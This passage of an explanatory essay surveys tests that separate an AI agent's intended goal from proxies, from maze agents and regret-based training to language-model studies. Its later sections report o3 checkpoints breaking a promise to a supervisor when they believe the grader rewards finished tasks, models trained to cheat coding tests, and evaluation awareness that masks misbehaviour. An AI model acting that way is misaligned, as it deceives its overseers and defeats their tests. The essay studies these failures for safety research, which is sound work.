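The list of states is the biggest problem. If the experimenter of the colour-and-shape mazes had listed "yellow gem" and "red line" as states and estimated a reward for each, the estimates would have fitted the agent's choices well. But the experimenter would not have learned from them that some agents apparently looked for whatever showed up in the green channel, because no state on the list corresponded to that. The experimenter could instead treat every possible picture as a state. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values of 256 levels each per pixel, allows $256^{12288}$ states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is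 only 98,304, but each experiment would have to reveal the agent's action for every one of those pictures.

The experimenter also sees only the agent's runs, not the policy itself, and the agent's action may depend on more than the present state. When Shah and colleagues repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, they used a network with memory, so their agents could act differently in the same place depending on what had happened earlier.

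Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal in every new environment, as though it planned its route afresh in each one. But a network trained on one set of levels may be clumsy on others. Under the assumption of optimality, a single mistake can rule out the agent's true reward, and enough mistakes can rule out everything except constant rewards. An experimenter left with only constant rewards should suspect the assumption. Cao and colleagues allow the agent to make mistakes, but assume that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. An agent that never learned to climb a ledge doesn't fit that pattern, because it fails to climb however much the coin on top is worth.

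### Detours

Shard theory holds that training gives an agent several drives that different situations activate. Its proponents have suggested a simpler test. The experimenter puts several cues from training in different places, so that going to one takes the agent away from another, and then varies the distances. An agent that goes out of its way to reach a cue must value it to some degree.

How much value a detour implies depends on what it costs. Suppose a coin worth 1 lies $n$ steps to the right of the agent, a yellow gem worth $b$ lies $n$ steps to the left, and touching the coin ends the episode. Going straight to the coin is worth $\gamma^{n}$, and fetching the gem first is worth $b\gamma^{n}+\gamma^{3n}$. The agent should fetch the gem first if

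$$b>1-\gamma^{2n}.$$

With $n=5$ and the discount factor of 0.8 from Amin and Singh's mazes, the detour shows that the gem is worth at least 89 per cent as much as the coin. With a discount factor of 0.999, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, it shows only that the gem is worth at least 1 per cent as much. At that discount factor, each object would have to be 53 steps away to show that the gem is worth at least a tenth as much as the coin. The experimenter can estimate $b$ by finding the distance at which the agent stops making the detour, just as Amin and Singh do with the probabilities in their gambles.

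Unlike their method, a detour test doesn't need a complete list of states, but the experimenter must have thought of the cue. It can also give false positives, because the agent may be lost, following a habit such as taking keys first, or mistaking the gem for a coin. Running the same level with the gem invisible shows how often the agent goes that way anyway. A cue that was useful in training has to be tested in a level where it has no use, since even an agent that cares only about chests would otherwise make a detour for a key. If the agent makes no detour, it may still like the cue, but not enough to take the longer route.

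### Covering every pair of cues

Detour tests compare a few cues at a time. If two cues can mask each other, as the background and the object did in the UrbanCars pictures, the experimenter also wants to test every combination of each pair, with both cues present, only one, or neither. Testing all combinations of all cues, which statisticians call a full factorial design, takes $2^n$ tests for $n$ cues. Testing only the pairwise combinations takes far fewer tests, because each test covers many pairs.

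Software engineers have the same problem with settings that interact. They use covering arrays, which *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines for settings with two values. Each column is a cue and each row is a test. An array has strength $t$ if, for any $t$ of its columns, every possible sequence of $t$ zeros and ones appears in at least one row. Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* gives a six-row array that covers all pairs of five settings and an 11-row array that covers all triples. LogiGear Magazine gives a 13-row array that covers all triples of ten settings.

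| Cues | Tests to cover every pair | Tests to cover every triple | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 13 | 1,024 |

Six tests are also enough for all pairs of ten cues. One test contains no cues, and each cue appears in a different set of three of the other five tests. There are $\binom53=10$ such sets. Any two of them overlap because three plus three is more than five, so some test contains both cues. Neither set contains the other, so each cue also appears in a test without the other cue. With eight tests, the same construction covers all pairs of 35 cues, using sets of four of the other seven tests.

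A series of tests can cover every combination of every pair of cues without showing which cues the agent requires. Suppose four tests each use one object, which is only yellow in the first, only round in the second, only near the wall in the third, and all three in the fourth. For any two of these cues, the tests include both, neither, and each without the other. But if the agent goes only to the object with all three cues, it may require yellow and round, yellow and the wall, round and the wall, or all three. The experimenter then has to remove one cue at a time to find out which.

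Testing every pair of settings may not be enough either. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single setting triggered 67 per cent of the failures in one NASA application, while combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93 per cent and up to three for 98 per cent. Across the programs it discusses, no failure needed more than six settings, but testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more. Whether trained networks are similar is an open question. A programmer's mistake often causes a failure only when two or three specific conditions are met, whereas a network can add up weak evidence from many features.

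Games also limit which combinations an experimenter can build. A CoinRun coin can't be both against the end wall and in the middle of the level unless someone adds a second wall.

### Training on levels with high regret

The experimenter has so far chosen levels to learn about a finished agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar search during training, to find the levels that will correct the agent. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best achievable return:

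$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, and rare distinguishing levels, such as those with the cheese away from the corner, hardly affect that average. But a mouse that always goes to the corner can have a regret close to 1 on such a level. A program that searches for the level with the highest regret will therefore pick a distinguishing level, and training on it penalizes the mouse for ignoring the cheese.

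Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each approach. The theorem about ordinary training confirms that such training can produce a proxy-seeking policy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. It also shows that if the policy loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level, and a share $\beta$ of the levels after training are distinguishing, its average loss across the levels after training is more than $\beta C$.

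The other theorem concerns a policy whose highest regret on any level is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum possible. The agent in this setting sees the whole level, so some policy is best on every level, and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, so its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including mixtures that never came up in training. The theorem assumes that the search finds the worst level and that the reward is correct there. It covers only levels that the designer's game can produce.

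The experiments used the corner maze, the dish maze and the keys-and-chests maze. The dish maze biased the agent towards the dish proxy, because the agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one. When each had one channel, all the methods became somewhat resistant to the dish proxy, even with few distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training on randomly generated levels failed in the corner maze and the keys-and-chests maze until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough. There is no universal threshold, since these figures differ from each other and from the 2 per cent that Koch and colleagues reported for CoinRun.

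Even a small percentage of the training levels is a large number. Training in the corner maze ran for 200 million steps, in rounds of 256 parallel games with 128 steps each. If each game got one new level per round, the agent saw about 1.6 million levels. When 1 per cent of them came from the generator that places the cheese at random, the agent saw roughly 16,000 such levels and still went for the corner.

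One regret-based method, a version of prioritized level replay, stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the corner maze, both methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret. It then resisted the proxy in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000, or about 16 levels in a whole run of ordinary training. ACCEL could make many similar levels by editing each distinguishing level it found.

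These methods take longer to run because they play extra levels to decide which to keep. A run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes instead of 40. But in the dish maze, when distinguishing levels were very rare, ordinary training was less effective after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

### Where the search for regret fails

Prioritized replay can only store levels that the generator has produced, so it does worse as distinguishing levels get rarer and cannot help if there are none. ACCEL has the same weakness if its edits don't move the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the generator always put the cheese in the corner. That result depended on someone deciding to make the cheese movable. A search over levels can break a correlation only if some level or edit in its range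 breaks it.

The other weak point is the estimate of regret. Nobody can compute the best achievable return outside small mazes, so the researchers also used an estimate, which subtracts the agent's current return on a level from its highest return so far on that level. This works only if the agent has done better by accident at least once. If it has always ignored the cheese on a level, its highest and current returns are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero too.

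Such accidents are common enough when the goal is one piece of cheese, but much rarer in a maze with ten keys and only three chests, where a good score takes a sequence of correct moves. With the estimated regret, ACCEL did worse in the keys-and-chests maze than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think its greater freedom to edit levels hurt it, because the wrong estimates misled it more.

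Return is easy to measure, but searching for levels with a low return cannot replace searching for levels with high regret, because it also selects levels that nobody can solve. When the researchers tried it in the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the stored levels, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary corner levels, and the agents did not learn to do anything well. Regret is zero on a level that nobody can solve, so a search for high regret does not select such levels.

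### Training levels as tests

A level with moved cheese is an informative test because an agent that learned "go to the corner" would fail it. Once training includes such levels, an agent that follows this proxy gets a low score. An agent with nearly any goal that fits the new training levels would also pass more levels of the same kind, so a pass is only weak evidence for one of these goals over another. The agent may now be following the cheese or whatever appears in the cheese's input channel, and changing the cheese's position cannot distinguish these two goals.

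New levels of the same kind can still show how thoroughly the training worked. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, they found blind spots where some agents did badly, even among those trained to high regret standards. But checking for another proxy requires breaking a correlation that was intact throughout training. A designer with a limited list of suspected cues has to divide it between training and testing, because training does nothing to correct a correlation held back for testing.

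## Decorrelating tests for language models

To decorrelate features in a test for a language model, an experimenter can change one feature of a written task and keep the rest fixed. For example, Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door from their text maze but left the useless key. Isolating a feature is harder in text than in a maze game, since changing a few words can also change a task's length, tone and difficulty. Language models are also trained on so much text before the experiment starts that nobody knows every correlation in their training data.

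### A needless question

Shah and colleagues published an early example in 2022. They tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion adjustable weights, without retraining it. They put ten short dialogues into its prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. In each dialogue, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $q+f$. The computer asks for the two values and then gives the answer. In all ten dialogues, the goals "ask for the values you lack" and "ask something before you answer" lead to the same behaviour.

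The test used 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked for the right values. With none, it still asked for a value, even though the prompt described a computer that handles "zero or more unknown variables". Given $6+2$, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 after the person replied "6".

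Testing Gopher on a sum without unknowns rules out both the intended goal and "always ask two questions", but leaves at least two other possibilities. The model may ask at least one question per conversation, or it may have learned to ask a question whenever it sees the word "Evaluate". A second sum without unknowns in the same conversation would distinguish them, because only a model with the second rule would ask again. The example is now mainly of historical interest, since Gopher dates from 2021 and had only ten dialogues to learn from.

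Shah and colleagues also discuss a less certain case, in which InstructGPT gave an informative answer to a question about committing a crime. OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned "be informative" from innocuous questions, where an informative answer is also harmless. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers in training, in which case the feedback was at fault. To interpret a decorrelating test, an experimenter has to know which goals fit the training data.

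### A dispatcher with two rules

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote their own data about an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to crews. One rule, the Charter, gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, with further criteria for ties. The other rule, Coin, gives it to the cheapest crew. Since the Charter never mentions cost, the researchers could make the rules agree or disagree by changing only the crews' prices.

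The models first trained on synthetic documents, such as manuals and memos, about dispatchers who follow one of the two rules. A control group trained on unrelated text instead. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between a model's original training and its fine-tuning, the shorter training for particular tasks. After general training in following instructions, every model trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both rules pick the same crew. Finally, the researchers tested the models on assignments where the rules pick different crews.

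The same examples produced opposite behaviour in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, depending on the text it had been trained on earlier. It chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time if that text was about the Charter, and the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if it was about Coin.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew only 46 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of test assignments in which a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, chose the Charter's crew, and includes the control group.

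| Earlier reading | Rules agree in every example | 2 per cent of examples favour the Charter | 2 per cent of examples favour Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about the Charter | 65 | 88 | 9 |
| Unrelated text | 22 | 65 | 8 |
| Documents about Coin | 12 | 67 | 3 |

Without relevant reading, Gemma mostly chose the cheapest crew, so price was its default proxy. A few distinguishing examples had an effect much larger than their share of the data, as in CoinRun, where moving the coin on 2 per cent of levels made a large difference.

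A model that picks the crew the Charter calls for may be following the whole Charter or only the clauses that its examples happened to use. To test this, Baines and colleagues trained models on examples that always followed the Charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses. The models learned the other five clauses almost perfectly. When an assignment depended on one of the two missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the Charter and 19 per cent if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. Reading about the Charter helped, but neither explanation fits the results well, because a model following the whole Charter should score close to 100 per cent and one following only five clauses should do no better than a model that had not read about it.

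A second experiment used "Python 4", an invented programming language. The models read about all its rules, then practised on code that used only four of them. As they practised, they used four other rules less often. "Write Python 4" and "write code like the examples" both fit the practice data, and the models moved towards the second.

Baines and colleagues also raised the price of the Charter's crew step by step, as an experimenter can lengthen a detour to measure how much an agent values a cue. Models trained only on examples where the rules agree kept choosing that crew as its price rose. After training with 2 per cent Coin examples, models chose it much less often as the price rose. This suggests that the few Coin examples gave price some weight in the decision, rather than replacing one rule with another.

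In conversation, the model that followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and the one that followed it 13 per cent of the time showed about equal knowledge and endorsement of it, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

The effect of reading about the Charter also depended on the training method. In another Gemma model, it raised Charter choices by 34 points when the model then learned from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement from similarly ambiguous assignments.

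Most of these results come from one seed per condition. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new seed could reverse a maze agent's preference, so a modest difference such as 37 versus 26 per cent may not replicate. The effect of the 2 per cent of Coin examples is better supported, because it appeared in three models of different sizes.

### When the proxy is the grader

The hardest proxy to separate from the intended goal is "do what scores well when tested". During training, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's output. A model could learn to do the task, or to predict what the grader rewards and do that. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

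An ordinary decorrelating test can't separate the intended goal from the goal of scoring well if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A model whose goal is a good score then does what it predicts the tester wants, which is usually the intended behaviour. Every recognized test is thus a non-distinguishing level, and passing a thousand of them doesn't change the odds between the two goals. More varied training doesn't help either, since a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in the new situations too. This is an especially hard case to resolve of the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues define.

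Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, keep the task fixed and change what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour $f$ and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same task. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies show $f$, the measure is

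$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to describe two authorities with opposed wishes. In pilot experiments, when the documents described only one authority's wishes, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same, so following the grader and following the user again produced the same behaviour.

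The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish the work. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 24 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

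The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make the model dishonest. The results show that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else.

The method gave similar results for harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training, while the influence of those three relative to one another changed little. A general improvement in recalling documents is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have affected all the comparisons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained models to cheat on coding tests, and these also responded more to the grader than the original models did. In one of them,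 swapping the preferences had an average effect of 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership models, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had not learned its intended goal well. Even if they are right, someone who didn't know how it had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

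The main result comes from a single training run, and several candidate goals remain. The late checkpoint may pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. It may instead give more weight to an authority that the researchers did not include, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

### What evaluation awareness shows about goals

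Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Such figures usually come from the model's written reasoning, so they include only cases where the model mentions the test.

Højmark and colleagues measured how often models reason about a grader. On tasks designed to elicit this reasoning, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent. The written reasoning therefore seems to miss some cases in which the model acts with the grader in mind.

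A model's awareness that it is being tested is evidence about its goals only if the model behaves differently when it is aware. A model with the intended goal may notice the test and do exactly what it would have done anyway. The overall percentages don't show whether behaviour changes with awareness.

The percentages help show how far to trust a good test result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of the tests it does. If it recognizes 2 per cent of the tests, the experimenter sees misbehaviour in 9.8 per cent of all tests. If it recognizes 20.6 per cent, the figure falls to 7.9 per cent, although the model's goal hasn't changed. That error is modest, but if the model recognized 90 per cent of the tests, the experimenter would see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent.

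Højmark and colleagues give examples of models' awareness of being tested spoiling a test of whether they try to please graders or users. When the prompt set a grader's preference against the user's, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. It gave the intended answer while still trying to please a grader. The researchers chose these transcripts by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. This problem is also why the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training rather than in the prompt. A more capable model might notice that change too, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working.

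### Could a capable system resolve the ambiguity itself?

One reader of a post about CoinRun argued that capable systems will solve this problem themselves. A system good enough to do science should notice, when it first sees a coin in the middle of a level, that its past rewards fit two hypotheses. It should give both roughly equal probability, then ask a person or try each option, and update on the result. The reader argued that a system that can't do this can't do science either, so it is less dangerous unless it is unusually persuasive or controls weapons.

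This argument requires the system to notice that its training fits two goals and to want to pursue the one its designers meant.

The evidence on whether models notice ambiguity is mixed. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that models struggled to cover the different readings of an ambiguous request with prompting alone, and did better after training for the task. The study concerns users' requests, not a model's own goals. Later models may well do better, so an objection to the reader's argument shouldn't depend on models failing to notice ambiguity.

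Motivation is the weaker part of the argument. If training has produced an agent that wants to go right, seeing the coin in an unusual place gives it no reason to reconsider. It may work out that its designers wanted it to get the coin, but knowing this doesn't change what it wants. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user called Alice before the pandemic. It later knows that she would rather meet by video call, but books a restaurant anyway.

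Højmark and colleagues found something close to this in a real model. In one transcript, again chosen by hand, the late o3 checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but it breaks its promise after working out that the grader would reward a finished task. It therefore acted against what it knew its developers wanted. A case from Baines and colleagues is less clear. A model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning before picking the cheapest crew, but the researchers can't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

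An experimenter could test the two parts in separate conversations. The first would ask the model which goals fit a set of examples. The second would give it a new case where those goals call for different actions, with an easy way to ask for clarification. A model that lists both goals in the first conversation but follows the proxy without asking in the second can identify the ambiguity but isn't motivated to resolve it. Asking a question would not prove that a model has this motivation, though. Gopher needlessly asked what 6 was, and a model pursuing a high score will ask if it expects the grader to reward questions. The experimenter should also check whether the model acts on the answer when it goes against the proxy.

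The argument does hold for a system that is uncertain about what its designers want and is motivated to find out. Shah and colleagues suggest building one that keeps every policy that fits the training data and defers to a person when those policies disagree. They warn that it could be too cautious if it acts only when all the policies agree, and that averaging the policies makes the result depend heavily on the prior. The system would also fail to ask about any goal that none of its policies represents.

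### Evidence from inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity can help when its behaviour and written reasoning don't distinguish between the candidate goals. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal activity, showed that the model distinguishes environments where cheating is easier from those where it is harder, and that this distinction grew during training.

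A model that cares only about the user may still represent the grader, just as the maze agent could track the cheese without wanting it. Steering provides better evidence because researchers change the model's internal activity directly and observe its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers steered Fable 5 against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. If equally strong steering in arbitrary directions does less damage, then the model was using that representation.

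Steering can also separate candidates without changing the wording of the task, so the prompt gives the model no extra clue that it is being tested. But the researcher has to decide what to look for. To train a probe for "this is a test", the researcher collects examples of tests and of real use. If the tests are also shorter and tidier, the probe may detect tidiness instead, and the researcher has to break that correlation before trusting it. Researchers who probe only for the grader would also miss a model that mainly follows some other authority, such as the Model Spec.
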